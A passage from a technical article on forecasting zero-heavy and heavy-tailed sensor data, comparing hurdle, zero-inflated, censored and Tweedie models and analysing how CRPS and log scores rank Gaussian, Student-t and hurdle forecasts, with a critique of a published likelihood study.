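A hurdle Poisson has P(0) = 1 − π and spreads the remaining probability over the positive counts in Poisson proportions:

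P(k) = π λᵏe^(−λ) / (k!(1 − e^(−λ))) for k ≥ 1.

If π = (1 − ω)(1 − e^(−λ)), the two formulas agree at every count, so every zero-inflated Poisson is a hurdle Poisson. Solving for ω gives ω = 1 − π/(1 − e^(−λ)), which is negative when π is larger than 1 − e^(−λ). Unlike a zero-inflated Poisson, a hurdle Poisson can therefore have fewer zeros than a plain Poisson. Suppose we model a server's requests per minute with λ = 2, and an automatic health check sends at least one request in almost every minute. A plain Poisson gives 13.5% zeros. If only 5% of minutes have no requests, a hurdle Poisson can match this with π = 0.95, but a zero-inflated Poisson would need ω to be about −0.10.

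The zero-inflated model is useful when the cause of each zero matters. With ω = 0.3 and λ = 2, zeros make up 39% of readings, and 76% of them come from the replacement step. Tuzhilina and Zhen (2026), in *A Probabilistic Model for Zero-Inflated Count Tensors with Structured Latent Representations*, use a model of this kind for counts of contacts between stretches of DNA in single cells. Limited sequencing hides many real contacts, so they build a classifier to separate the resulting "false" zeros from the Poisson zeros, which they call "structural". Many other statisticians use "structural" for the extra zeros, so the term's meaning depends on the paper.

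Sorting zeros in this way relies on the Poisson assumption, because the data contain only the total share of zeros. In a hurdle model, the classifier accounts for every zero. Pitkin and colleagues chose the hurdle model partly for this reason and partly because it is easier to compute. The zero-inflated likelihood doesn't split into separate parts for ω and λ, since a zero affects both. For continuous readings, the two models are equivalent, because a continuous distribution never produces an exact zero.

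The tobit model, a censored model that James Tobin introduced in 1958 for household spending on durable goods, is older than hurdle models. Like the censored rain model in the first section, it records a zero whenever a hidden normal variable is negative. Cragg's model includes it as the special case where π = Φ(μ/σ) and G is the same normal distribution cut off at zero. This ties the chance of a non-zero reading to its size. If μ falls from −0.5σ to −1.5σ with σ unchanged, the chance of a non-zero reading falls from 31% to 7%, and the average non-zero reading falls from 0.64σ to 0.44σ. This is reasonable for a gas concentration near the detection limit, but it suits rare, heavy summer storms poorly unless the network also raises σ.

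The Tweedie distribution, which Bent Jørgensen named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, describes a total. Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *fable.intermittent*, write it as a sum of N amounts, where N is a Poisson count with mean λ and each amount has the same gamma distribution. If N is zero, so is the total. In terms of its mean μ, dispersion φ and power ρ (between 1 and 2), the variance is φμ^ρ and the probability of zero is

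P(0) = e^(−λ) = exp(−μ^(2−ρ) / (φ(2 − ρ))).

With μ = 2 and ρ = 1.2, the probability of a zero is 11% at φ = 1 and 58% at φ = 4. An hour's rain fits the description well because it can be treated as the sum of several showers. All three parameters affect both the zeros and the amounts, so the model needs fewer parameters, but its forecasts are distorted if the description is wrong. In the same work, a forecasting model called TWEES weakens this link by forecasting the probability of a non-zero reading separately and then solving for the φ that reproduces it.

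The Tweedie density has no closed form and requires an infinite sum. A faster implementation in the same work cuts evaluation time by a factor of 15 on average, but the work still keeps ρ between 1.2 and 1.8, partly for numerical stability. Many machine-learning libraries offer a "Tweedie loss" that avoids the sum, but it only roughly approximates the density, and models trained with it produce point forecasts.

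| Model | Probability of zero | Zeros it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle | 1 − π | Nothing happened, and the size of an event follows its own rules | Dry hours, idle machines |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | ω + (1 − ω)e^(−λ) | Some counts are truly zero, and others are lost | Step counter that may be off the wrist |
| Censored normal | Φ(−μ/σ) | The value was too small to register | Gas below the detection limit |
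| Tweedie | e^(−λ) | A total over a random number of events, sometimes none | Rain from separate showers |

All four can be written as a hurdle with some π and some G, so a plain hurdle with a flexible G is a safe default for forecasting when the cause of the zeros is unclear, though it can't recover the true value of a censored or lost reading.

### Choosing G

Because the hurdle model handles zeros separately, G only has to fit the non-zero readings. The usual candidates for G differ mainly in their tails. The gamma distribution, which the intermittent-demand model iETS uses for positive values, has an exponential tail, so the log score of an extreme reading grows in proportion to its size. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the reading is Gaussian, has a heavier tail. For an hour with 30 mm at the rain gauge, the density loss is 17.4 under the gamma distribution and 11.6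 under a log-normal with the same mean and variance.

A distribution that matches the mean and variance of the data can still fit the rest of the data poorly. In the All of Us data, the non-zero hours have a mean of about 455 steps and a standard deviation of about 777. With these values, the 25% quantile is 17 steps for a gamma distribution and 105 for a log-normal, while the observed value is 40.

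Small counts need a discrete G. The usual choice is a negative binomial distribution because its variance, μ + αμ² for mean μ and dispersion α, can exceed the mean, as it did for the bankruptcies. This distribution also produces zeros, and there are two ways to remove them. *Switch-Hurdle* and the bankruptcy model truncate it by dropping the zero and dividing the other probabilities by 1 − P(0). With μ = 2 and α = 0.5, P(0) is 25% and the mean of the positive counts rises to 2.67. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds 1 to every draw, so no division is necessary. The resulting hurdle distribution can have one peak at zero and another at a positive count, whereas a plain negative binomial has only one peak.

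A Student-t is a good G for a sensor that is either off or close to a working level with occasional spikes, such as the pressure in a pump that runs at about 4 bar. If the sensor cannot read below zero, the density has to be divided by 1 − T(−μ/σ), where T is the distribution function of a standard Student-t. At ν = 4 this function has a simple form:

T(t) = ½ + ⅜u − u³/32, with u = t/√(1 + t²/4).

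For the pump, with σ = 0.2 bar, the correction is negligible. It matters when μ is close to zero. At μ = σ/2, for example, the untruncated curve puts 32% of its probability below zero. The collapse described above can also happen with this G if the sensor gets stuck, because the likelihood is unbounded when more than a fraction ν/(1+ν) of the non-zero readings from similar moments are identical.

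A hurdle model handles zeros separately, so the positive readings can be modelled on a log scale. However, putting a Student-t on the logarithm to get heavy tails gives a log-Student-t distribution, which has no finite mean for any value of ν. The mean would be the average of eˣ over a Student-t variable x, and eˣ grows exponentially while the density of x falls only as a power of x. For example, if rainfall in wet hours has a median of 3 mm, with a scale of 0.5 on the logarithm and ν = 4, the model predicts more than 3 metres of rain in about one wet hour in 12,600.

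If the hurdle model uses a log-Student-t distribution for the positive values, both its mean and its CRPS are infinite. The probability of exceeding z falls only like (log z)^(−ν), so the integral of its square diverges. Software that estimates the CRPS from random draws will still return a finite number, but that number does not converge as the sample grows. The quantiles and the log score remain usable. A forecaster who needs a mean or a CRPS can truncate the distribution at the sensor's maximum reading or use a log-normal instead.

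### Scaling

Networks trained on many sensors need inputs of similar size, but dividing each series by its mean works badly when most readings are zero. If a sensor reads zero 95% of the time and 10 on average otherwise, its mean is 0.5, so a typical non-zero reading becomes 20 after scaling. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues divide by the mean of the non-zero values, which makes a typical non-zero reading 1. Damato, Zambon and colleagues use the median of the positive values, which a single spike barely changes. If a series has no non-zero values yet, neither scale can be computed, and the forecaster has to use one from similar sensors.

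Subtracting the mean is a mistake with a hurdle model because it shifts the zeros, so the classifier no longer detects them. If the pipeline has to standardise the inputs, it should record which readings were zero beforehand. Dividing by a scale s keeps the zeros and changes the density of the non-zero readings by a known factor. Converting the log score to the original units adds log s for each non-zero reading and nothing for the zeros.

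Scaling the training targets works only if G is continuous. A count distribution assigns zero probability to non-integer values such as 0.3 requests, so its training targets must stay whole numbers. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues therefore scale only the past readings fed to the network, and multiply the output's scale-dependent parameters by s before computing the likelihood.

### Zeros in runs

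Zeros usually come in runs. Suppose an hour is wet with probability 70% after a wet hour and 10% after a dry one, so 25% of hours are wet in the long run. A forecast that treats the hours as independent gets this share right, but it gives six dry hours in a row a probability of 0.75⁶ ≈ 18%, when the true probability is 0.75 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 44%.

To forecast the next reading, the network can account for runs of zeros by making π depend on recent readings. Forecasting totals or run lengths over several steps is harder. If the network outputs the parameters for all future steps at once and the forecaster samples each step separately, the simulated readings are too independent of one another. Drawing one reading, feeding it back as an input and then drawing the next preserves the runs but takes more computation.

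Some models describe the runs of zeros directly. The bootstrap method of Willemain and colleagues, which *fable.intermittent* includes, uses a two-state Markov chain like the one in the rain example. *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* (2020) models the waiting time between non-zero readings with a shifted negative binomial distribution, so the chance that a run of zeros ends can depend on how long it has lasted. If the waiting times are geometric, this chance is constant and the zeros are independent. If the waiting times are more variable than that, the chance falls as the run goes on, which is typical of a machine that works in bursts.

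Pitkin and colleagues instead let each event temporarily raise the probability π of further events. In one of their simulated series, the logit log(π/(1 − π)) is −3.2 when there have been no recent events, which makes π 3.9%. Each event adds a total of 3.1 to the logit, spread over the following days. If the whole effect fell on the next day, π would rise to 47.5%.

### Readings that are almost zero

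Many sensors never report an exact zero when idle. An idle flow meter may read 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03 litres per minute because of electrical noise. The training data then contain no zeros, so π goes to 1 and G has to cover both the noise and the real flow. The simplest remedy is to choose a threshold c and set every reading between −c and c to zero before training.

The noise in the idle readings determines how large c should be. If that noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.06 lets through 0.27% of idle readings, or about four false events a day at one reading a minute. A threshold of 0.08 lets through about one every 11 days. G should start at c, for example by modelling y − c, because otherwise it wastes probability on values below c, which the model now treats as zeros.

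A threshold also removes small real flows. It would hide a slow leak of 0.05 litres per minute, so a meter that has to detect leaks needs a different approach, such as a mixture of a narrow distribution for the noise and a wide one for the flow. If the meter's zero point drifts by more than c, every idle reading becomes an event and the classifier fails, so operators should re-estimate the idle level regularly. They should also apply the same threshold when they score the forecasts, because the forecast gives no density to non-zero readings below c, such as an idle reading of 0.01 left in the test data.

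## How do these distributions change the CRPS compared with a Gaussian?

A Student-t forecast has only a slightly better CRPS than a Gaussian of about the right width, because the CRPS grows in proportion to the size of a miss and the extreme tails of a forecast hardly affect it. The Student-t gains more when outliers have made the fitted Gaussian too wide. A hurdle model can be much better than a Gaussian if the data contain many zeros.

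### Formulas for the Gaussian and the Student-t

Jordan and colleagues give closed forms that replace the CRPS integral for many distributions. With z = (y − μ)/σ, the CRPS of a Gaussian is

σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ is the standard normal density. For a Student-t with ν above 1 it is

σ [z(2F(z) − 1) + 2f(z)(ν + z²)/(ν − 1) − c],

where f and F are the density and distribution function of the standard Student-t, and

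c = 2√ν B(½, ν − ½) / ((ν − 1) B(½, ν/2)²).

B is the beta function, B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). At ν = 4, c is 15π/64 ≈ 0.736.

In both formulas, the first two terms add up to the average distance from the forecast to the reading, E|X − y|, and the last subtracts half the average distance between two draws from the forecast, ½E|X − X′|. When the reading is far from μ, the first two terms add up to about |y − μ|, so the CRPS is about |y − μ| − 0.564σ for a Gaussian and |y − μ| − 0.736σ for a Student-t with ν = 4. In the cold store, where σ = 0.5 °C, the open-door reading of 9 °C has a CRPS of 4.72 °C under the Gaussian and 4.63 °C under the Student-t. The log scores for the same reading were 50.2 and 8.4.

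The Student-t CRPS formula becomes inaccurate near ν = 1 because it subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. For a reading equal to the location parameter, with ν = 1.1, it subtracts 6.72 from 7.13 to get 0.41. At ν = 1.000001, both numbers are about 640,000, and 32-bit floats of that size are 0.06 apart, which is large relative to the correct answer of 0.44. An output head that sets ν to a softplus plus 1 can produce values this close to 1, so a higher floor on ν is safer.

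### A heavy tail hardly changes the CRPS

Suppose the readings come from a Student-t with ν = 4 and σ = 1, which has variance 2. The table compares the correct forecast with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

| Reading | Gaussian CRPS | Student-t CRPS | Gaussian log score | Student-t log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 2.31 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
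| 10 | 9.20 | 9.27 | 26.3 | 9.1 |
| Average over all readings | 0.743 | 0.736 | 1.766 | 1.682 |

The Gaussian's average CRPS is only 0.9% worse than the Student-t's, and its average log score is 0.084 nats worse. The Student-t has the better average CRPS because it is sharper near the centre, where most readings fall. At a reading of 10, the Gaussian has the better CRPS, although its log score is almost three times as high.

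A general identity explains why the tails matter so little. Weng and Liu (2026), in *SHADE*, use the fact that a forecast's average CRPS exceeds that of the true distribution by exactly

∫ (F(z) − P(z))² dz,

where P is the true distribution function. In the tails, F and P are both close to 0 or both close to 1, so the gap between them is small and its square is tiny. In this example, 0.75% of readings lie more than 5 from the centre. The two distribution functions differ by at most 0.0035 there, and that region contributes about 0.3% of the total CRPS gap. The same readings contribute about two thirds of the gap in the log score.

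Most of the small CRPS gap arises because the Gaussian is too wide in the middle. Reducing its standard deviation from 1.41 to 1.18 brings its average CRPS to within 0.2% of the Student-t's. However, the narrower Gaussian gives even less density to distant readings, so its log score gap to the Student-t grows from 0.084 to 0.121 nats.

The log score is also noisier than the CRPS because it is sensitive to the tails. The Gaussian log score contains the square of the reading, so its variance depends on the average fourth power, which is infinite for a Student-t with ν = 4. A few readings can therefore determine which forecast has the better average log score. The CRPS difference between the two forecasts never exceeds about 0.1 on any reading, and roughly 300 independent readings are enough to detect the average difference of 0.007. Sensor readings are rarely independent, so a real comparison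 would need more.

### Outliers make the fitted Gaussian too wide

A Gaussian does much worse on the CRPS when outliers have inflated its standard deviation. In the earlier example, where 1% of readings were at +20 or −20, the fitted Gaussian had a standard deviation of 2.23, while the ordinary readings had a standard deviation of 1. The table adds the CRPS to the log scores from that example.

| Forecast | CRPS, ordinary readings | CRPS, spikes | Average CRPS | Average log score |
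|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 2.23 | 0.69 | 18.7 | 0.873 | 2.22 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.56 | 19.4 | 0.753 | 3.41 |
| Student-t, ν = 4, σ = 0.86 | 0.57 | 19.4 | 0.753 | 1.56 |

The fitted Gaussian is wide, and its average CRPS is 16% higher than the Student-t's. Almost all of the difference comes from the ordinary readings, although the Gaussian is slightly better on the spikes. It also has a better log score than the narrow Gaussian, but the narrow one has a better CRPS because it describes 99% of the readings correctly.

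The Student-t does well on both the CRPS and the log score. Its CRPS is nearly the same as the narrow Gaussian's and close to 0.752, the best possible average, which comes from forecasting the true distribution with its spikes. The Student-t improves the CRPS here by keeping outliers from widening the forecast, and the heavy tail itself contributes almost nothing. A Gaussian fitted to cleaned data would have nearly the same CRPS but a very poor log score whenever a spike occurred.

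### Experiments in which only the log score moves

Weng and Liu's experiments show the same contrast in SHADE, a neural forecaster. SHADE is a diffusion model, which generates forecasts by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It stops before all the noise is gone, so its forecasts keep some heavy-tailed noise. On a simulated signal with added Student-t noise (ν = 3, signal-to-noise ratio 0.1), stopping early changed the CRPS from 0.705 to 0.704, while the log score fell from 20.61 to 1.25. In a second test, with noise whose volatility changes over time, the CRPS went from 0.574 to 0.573 and the log score from 15.90 to 1.21.

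Some of the drop in the log score may come from how researchers compute it for sampled forecasts. A finite set of samples has no density, so they have to smooth it first. Jordan and colleagues warn that the score can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing when a reading falls in the tail. The CRPS needs no smoothing because it uses only distances among the samples and the reading.

On real data, the ranking of two models can depend on the score used. Weng and Liu compared SHADE with PatchTST, a transformer model, and several other forecasters on exchange rates, cryptocurrency prices, electricity consumption, road traffic and energy futures. SHADE had a better log score than PatchTST on all five data sets, but PatchTST had a better CRPS on all five. For hourly electricity consumption, the log scores were 0.334 for SHADE and 0.453 for PatchTST, and the CRPS values were 0.304 and 0.282.

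In simulations, stopping early improved the median CRPS by 21.7% when the tails were extremely heavy, as heavy as those of a Student-t with ν of 1.3 or less, but hardly changed it when the tails were lighter. Few sensors produce noise with extremely heavy tails, apart from some with frequent faults.

### The CRPS of a hurdle forecast

A hurdle forecast has a simple formula for the CRPS that works with any distribution G for the non-zero readings, provided G has a finite mean. Suppose the sensor never reads below zero, and let H(z) = 1 − G(z) be the probability that a non-zero reading exceeds z. The predictive distribution function is then F(z) = 1 − πH(z) for z ≥ 0 and zero below. For a reading y ≥ 0, the CRPS integral splits at y:

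CRPS(F, y) = ∫₀^y (1 − πH)² dz + ∫_y^∞ π²H² dz.

Expanding the first square gives

CRPS(F, y) = y − 2π ∫₀^y H dz + π² ∫₀^∞ H² dz.

Setting π = 1 gives the CRPS of G alone:

CRPS(G, y) = y − 2 ∫₀^y H dz + ∫₀^∞ H² dz.

At y = 0 only the last integral remains, so it equals CRPS(G, 0). Solving the formula for G for the integral from 0 to y and substituting it into the formula for F gives

CRPS(F, y) = π CRPS(G, y) + (1 − π)y − π(1 − π) CRPS(G, 0).

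When the reading is zero, this reduces to π² CRPS(G, 0). If the sensor can also read below zero, the formula holds with |y| in place of y.

Published formulas for particular distributions agree with this result. *Observation Assimilation Transformer Probabilistic Weather Analysis from Sparse Station Observations* (Donner, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2026) gives one for hourly rain, with a probability of zero and a log-normal G. The documentation of the Python package scoringrules, *Parametric forecast distributions*, lists one for an exponential distribution with extra probability at zero. Jordan and colleagues also implement a Student-t truncated at zero with a point mass there, which is a hurdle model with a truncated Student-t as G.

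The rain gauge from the previous section has π = 0.3 and a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1.5 mm, for which CRPS(G, 0) is 1.875 mm. A dry hour therefore has a CRPS of 0.09 × 1.875 = 0.17 mm. For an hour with 3 mm of rain, CRPS(G, 3) is 0.50 mm, and the CRPS of the whole forecast is

0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 3 − 0.21 × 1.875 = 1.86 mm.

The largest term is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 mm, the penalty for giving 70% probability to a dry hour. If the model had given rain a 90% probability (π = 0.9) with the same G, the CRPS would have been 0.58 mm.

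The choice of G matters even less if the non-zero readings are far from zero compared with their spread. Suppose a model gives a probability of π = 0.6 that the pump is running, at about 4 bar with σ = 0.2 bar. If the pump then reads exactly 4 bar, the CRPS is 0.71 bar with a Student-t (ν = 4) as G and 0.70 bar with a Gaussian of the same σ. Raising π to 0.95 reduces the Student-t CRPS to 0.07 bar, so for this sensor improving the classifier is far more useful than improving the shape of G.

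### How much a Gaussian loses on zeros

Suppose 70% of readings are zero and the rest follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the whole distribution has mean 0.3 and variance 0.51. The table compares the correct hurdle forecast with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

| Readings | Share | Gaussian CRPS | Hurdle CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 70% | 0.216 | 0.045 |
| Not zero (average) | 30% | 0.626 | 0.745 |
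| All (average) | 100% | 0.339 | 0.255 |

The Gaussian's average CRPS is 33% higher here, compared with 0.9% higher in the Student-t example. By the identity above, the loss depends on the gap between the distribution functions, which here is large in the middle of the distribution. The true distribution function jumps from 0 to 0.7 at zero, where the Gaussian's is 0.34.

The hurdle model has a worse CRPS than the Gaussian on non-zero readings because it put 70% of its probability on zero, far from a reading of 1 or 2, whereas the Gaussian had more probability nearby. Comparing the models only on non-zero readings would therefore lead to choosing the wrong one, and the fair comparison is the average CRPS over all readings.

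A narrow Gaussian with a mean of about 0.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.17 has a better average CRPS than the Gaussian in the table, but its score of 0.293 is still 15% worse than the hurdle model's. It also assigns almost no density to a reading of 1, so its log score for non-zero readings is very poor.

A forecast that is certain of zero every time has a CRPS equal to the reading, because its distance from the reading is the whole error. Its average here is 0.300, which is better than the Gaussian with the correct mean and variance. This is a weakness of the CRPS for rare events. If the non-zero readings have mean m, the forecast of certain zero has an average CRPS of πm, and the correct hurdle model has

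πm − π² CRPS(G, 0).

For an exponential G with mean m, CRPS(G, 0) = m/2, so the hurdle model's average CRPS is lower than that of a certain-zero forecast by a fraction π/2. That is 15% when 30% of readings are nonzero, 2.5% when 5% are, and 0.5% when 1% are. For a leak sensor that records an event once in a hundred readings, a correct forecast of the risk therefore has almost the same average CRPS as one that rules leaks out. The log score separates the two clearly, because a forecast that rules out every event gets an infinite score when the first one happens. But the log score has its own problem when the models treat zeros differently.

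### Log scores of densities and probabilities

The log score of a density isn't comparable with the log score of a probability. A density is a probability per millimetre or per degree, so it changes with the unit of measurement, whereas the probability that a hurdle model gives to a zero doesn't.

Suppose the readings in the last example are hourly rain in millimetres. The average log score is 0.91 for the hurdle model and 1.08 for the Gaussian, so the hurdle model seems better. If we convert the readings to centimetres, every density becomes ten times as large, and each log score based on a density falls by log 10 = 2.30. The Gaussian's average therefore falls by 2.30, to −1.22. The hurdle model's average falls by only 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.69, to 0.22, because it uses a density only for the 30% of readings that are not zero and a probability for the rest. Now the Gaussian seems better, although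 only the unit has changed. The CRPS of both models is divided by ten, so their CRPS ranking stays the same.

We can use log scores to compare two purely continuous models, because a change of units shifts both scores by the same amount. *Comparing Gaussian, gamma, and lognormal versions of regression model*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, makes this point but excludes hurdle models from it. We can also compare two hurdle models for the same sensor this way, because both give a probability to zero and a density to every other value. Log scores can therefore help to choose between a gamma and a log-normal distribution for the nonzero values.

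The log score can compare a hurdle model with a Gaussian only if both forecasts give probabilities, which is possible because real sensors report in steps. If a rain gauge reports in steps of 0.1 mm, the Gaussian's probability of a zero is its probability of the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 mm. The average log scores are then about 1.6 for the hurdle model and 3.4 for the Gaussian. The gap grows without limit as the steps get finer, because the Gaussian's probability of a zero shrinks with the step and the hurdle model's does not. The comparison should therefore use the sensor's actual resolution, and any report of the gap should state it.

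### What a nine-quantile CRPS leaves out

Benchmarks often approximate the CRPS from a few quantiles. The pinball loss of a quantile forecast q at level p is p(y − q) if the reading y is above q and (1 − p)(q − y) if it is below. The CRPS is twice the average of this loss over all levels between 0 and 1. *A Verifier from the Past* (Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses models that return only nine quantiles, at levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and substitutes the mean pinball loss over those levels for the CRPS.

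The tails have no effect on a score computed at these levels. In the first example, the equal-variance Gaussian is wider than the true Student-t at every level from 0.1 to 0.9 except the median, where they agree. It becomes too narrow only above the 97.5% quantile and below the 2.5% quantile. A nine-quantile score would therefore penalise this Gaussian only for being too wide, even though its 99.9% quantile is too low for setting alarm limits.

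The effect on hurdle forecasts is more serious. With 70% zeros, seven of the nine quantiles are zero, and only the top two depend on the size of the events. If fewer than 10% of readings are non-zero, all nine quantiles of the correct hurdle forecast are zero, so it gets the same score as a forecast that rules out every event. For such sensors, the CRPS has to be computed from the closed form or from many samples.

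### Averaging the CRPS over sensors

The CRPS is in the units of the reading, so a plain average over a thermometer and a counter of network bytes would depend almost entirely on the counter. To avoid this, forecasters usually divide each sensor's CRPS by that of the seasonal naive forecast. Benchmarks such as BOOM combine these ratios with a geometric mean, so a ratio of 2 on one sensor cancels a ratio of ½ on another.

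Both steps can fail for sensors that are constant most of the time. The naive forecast can have zero error on them, so Cohen and colleagues score a group of related BOOM series separately if any series in the group has a test window where that error is zero. Choudhry and colleagues divide by the error of a model's ordinary forecast on past data, and they leave out the windows where that error is zero.

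In the separate set, Cohen and colleagues average the unnormalized CRPS. Their Student-t mixture model, Toto, scores 0.025, compared with 0.003 for Moirai, the second-best model on the main benchmark. They found that Toto's prediction intervals were too wide on at least some of the flat series, and they suspect that the many large anomalies in its training data caused this. A forecast that put all its probability on the repeated value would score zero as long as the series stayed flat.

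The geometric mean has the opposite problem, because a single perfect forecast makes the whole mean zero. BOOM therefore uses a shifted geometric mean, which adds ε = 0.00001 to each ratio before taking logarithms. The choice of ε still matters. If three sensors have a ratio of 0.5 and a fourth has 0, the shifted mean is 0.03, although the model is only twice as good as the naive forecast on most sensors. With several thousand tasks, each perfect score lowers the mean by only about 0.15%.

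Cohen and colleagues also report that a few series with many zeros produce invalid CRPS values due to division by zero. They replace these values with the mean CRPS of the remaining series, so forecasting the zeros well in the affected series does not improve a model's score. This may understate the advantage of hurdle models on the series they suit best.

Dividing by a quantity that depends on the outcome can also stop the CRPS from being a proper scoring rule. Suppose a reading is equally likely to be 1 or 10, and an evaluator divides each CRPS by the reading. Errors on the small reading then count ten times as much, and the forecaster gets the best average score by giving the value 1 a probability of 91% instead of 50%. The distortion is smaller if the divisor is an average over many test windows, and it disappears if the divisor comes only from past data. For sensors with many zeros,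 the mean of the past non-zero readings is a reasonable divisor because it doesn't shrink during long idle periods. It also works for scaling a network's inputs.

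## What have experiments found for Student-t outputs?

In most published comparisons, networks trained with a Student-t score better than networks trained with a Gaussian. When both networks train properly on noise without extreme outliers, the gain in CRPS is usually 1 or 2%, close to the theoretical prediction in the previous section. Much larger gains come mostly from networks that fail to learn with a Gaussian loss but succeed with a Student-t. The error of the point forecast helps to separate these effects, because a better-shaped distribution improves the CRPS but hardly changes the point forecast, whereas steadier training improves both.

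### Gaussian and Student-t likelihoods on synthetic data

Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, compared Gaussian, skew-normal and Student-t likelihoods in Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. During training, the network processes each input ten times with different randomly drawn weights. The mean and standard deviation σ̂ of the ten outputs become the parameters of the likelihood. The Student-t has ν fixed at 5 and a scale of

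τ = σ̂ √((ν − 2)/ν) + 0.00001,

which gives it almost exactly the same variance as the Gaussian. No output head predicts the noise level, so the results carry over only partly to ordinary forecasting models.

The first test used the function y = x³ for x between −5 and 5, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. Hsia and colleagues trained networks of four shapes, each from 30 random starts. The table shows average results for 3,000 samples with Gaussian noise.

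| Network (layers × units) | Gaussian CRPS | Student-t CRPS | Gaussian squared error | Student-t squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.76 | 1.02 |
| 2 × 16 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 4 × 8 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 133 | 11 |
| 8 × 4 | 1.78 | 1.77 | 163 | 163 |

The only large difference is in the 4 × 8 networks. Over this range x³ has a variance of 2,232, so a constant forecast has about 250 times the squared error of a perfect one. The Gaussian 4 × 8 networks have nearly as much error as a constant forecast, so most of them learned almost nothing. Training stopped once the validation loss had failed to improve for ten passes through the data, which happened after 38 passes on average for these networks and 144 for the Student-t networks. Waiting longer before stopping or using a different learning rate might have helped some of them learn.

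The noise here is Gaussian, so heavy tails in the noise can't explain the Student-t's success. More likely, large errors early in training push σ̂ up without limit under a Gaussian loss but only weakly under a Student-t loss, as the gradients in the section on outliers imply.

The 8 × 4 networks failed with every likelihood. They failed again with 30,000 samples, where the CRPS was 1.65 for the Gaussian and 1.63 for the Student-t. The study's summary table lists this as a Student-t win with p < 0.001 because the failed networks differ so little between random starts.

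With only 300 samples, Gaussian outputs had a lower average CRPS than Student-t outputs in 11 of the 12 combinations of noise and network shape, and tied in the twelfth. The difference was statistically significant in five. Gaussian outputs did better even when the noise came from a Student-t. But the scores were between 1.6 and 3.1, more than ten times those of the best networks with 3,000 samples, so these networks were far from fully trained. A Gaussian loss favors wide forecasts more strongly when misses are large, and a poorly trained network should give wide forecasts.

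### When noise dominates the error

A second synthetic test shows the effect of the distribution itself more clearly. It has 20 inputs, five outputs and five families of noise. The Student-t had a significantly better CRPS in about four fifths of the 80 combinations of noise, sample size and network shape, and the Gaussian did in about a tenth. The table shows results for networks with two layers of 64 units, trained on 50,000 samples with a noise standard deviation of 15. At this level, most of the error comes from noise, and training problems matter less.

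| Noise | Gaussian CRPS | Student-t CRPS | Gaussian squared error | Student-t squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.745 | 2.745 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| Gamma | 2.677 | 2.648 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| Laplace | 2.682 | 2.623 | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| Log-normal | 2.731 | 2.544 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| Student-t (ν = 5) | 2.830 | 2.642 | 94.0 | 84.1 |

With Gaussian noise the two outputs are tied, and with gamma or Laplace noise the Student-t is 1 to 2% better. With log-normal noise its CRPS is 7% better although its squared error is slightly worse, so the gain comes from the distribution, not a better point forecast. With Student-t noise, the squared error also falls by 10%, so some of the gain must come from training.

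The Student-t's squared error was slightly higher than the Gaussian's on log-normal noise. Its gradients give distant readings little weight, which implies that its location settles below the mean of right-skewed noise. The Gaussian's location follows the mean, which minimises squared error. Hsia and colleagues instead explain the Student-t's higher error by saying that outliers pull its location towards them.

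The skew-normal did no better than the Gaussian in most tests, even with skewed noise. It can be asymmetric, but its tails are still thin.

### The failure at ν = 2

Hsia and colleagues chose ν = 5 after a trial with Gaussian noise and 3,000 samples. The CRPS was 0.14 for ν = 5, 7, 10 and 15, but 4.54 for ν = 2, and the squared error at ν = 2 was over 400 times as high. They took this as a reason to avoid very heavy tails.

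The formula for τ is enough to explain the failure. It is meant to match the Student-t's variance to σ̂², which is impossible at ν = 2 because the variance is infinite. The factor √((ν − 2)/ν) is then zero, so the scale is 0.00001 whatever the network outputs. The targets are normalised to a range of about 1, so a miss of 0.01 is a thousand times the scale. When a miss r is this large relative to the scale, the loss is nearly 3 log|r| plus a constant, and its slope is about 3/r. Readings that the network already fits well therefore influence training most, and distant readings have little effect.

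The trial therefore doesn't show how a Student-t with ν = 2 performs if its scale can adapt. In the earlier example with isolated spikes, ν = 2 with a fitted scale did about as well as ν = 4. A model that sets its scale by matching variances, as this one does, should keep ν well above 2, because even at ν = 2.1 the scale is only 0.22σ̂.

### How the study computes the CRPS

Hsia and colleagues give the usual integral for the CRPS but do not explain how they build the distribution function F. It could be the fitted Gaussian or Student-t, or the distribution of the 100 outputs they sample for each evaluation. If they used the samples, the scored forecasts are not Student-t distributions, and the likelihood affects the scores only through training. The gains on log-normal noise would then come from a better forecast width, which in theory is also the main source of CRPS gains.

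The synthetic scores are also not in the original units, since the noise in the x³ test has a variance of 9 but the best networks have a squared error of about 0.64. The comparisons within each table are still valid, but the absolute values mean little.

### Power-plant and electricity data

Hsia and colleagues also trained nine network shapes on each of two real data sets. One has 9,568 records from a gas-and-steam power plant, with temperature, pressure, humidity and exhaust vacuum as inputs and power output as the target. The other is German electricity demand, where the network forecasts the next 48 hours from the previous 192. The table shows some of the results.

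| Data | Network | Gaussian CRPS | Student-t CRPS | Gaussian absolute error | Student-t absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 1 × 32 | 1.78 | 1.77 | 2.53 | 2.50 |
| Power plant | 8 × 32 | 1.92 | 1.89 | 2.59 | 2.55 |
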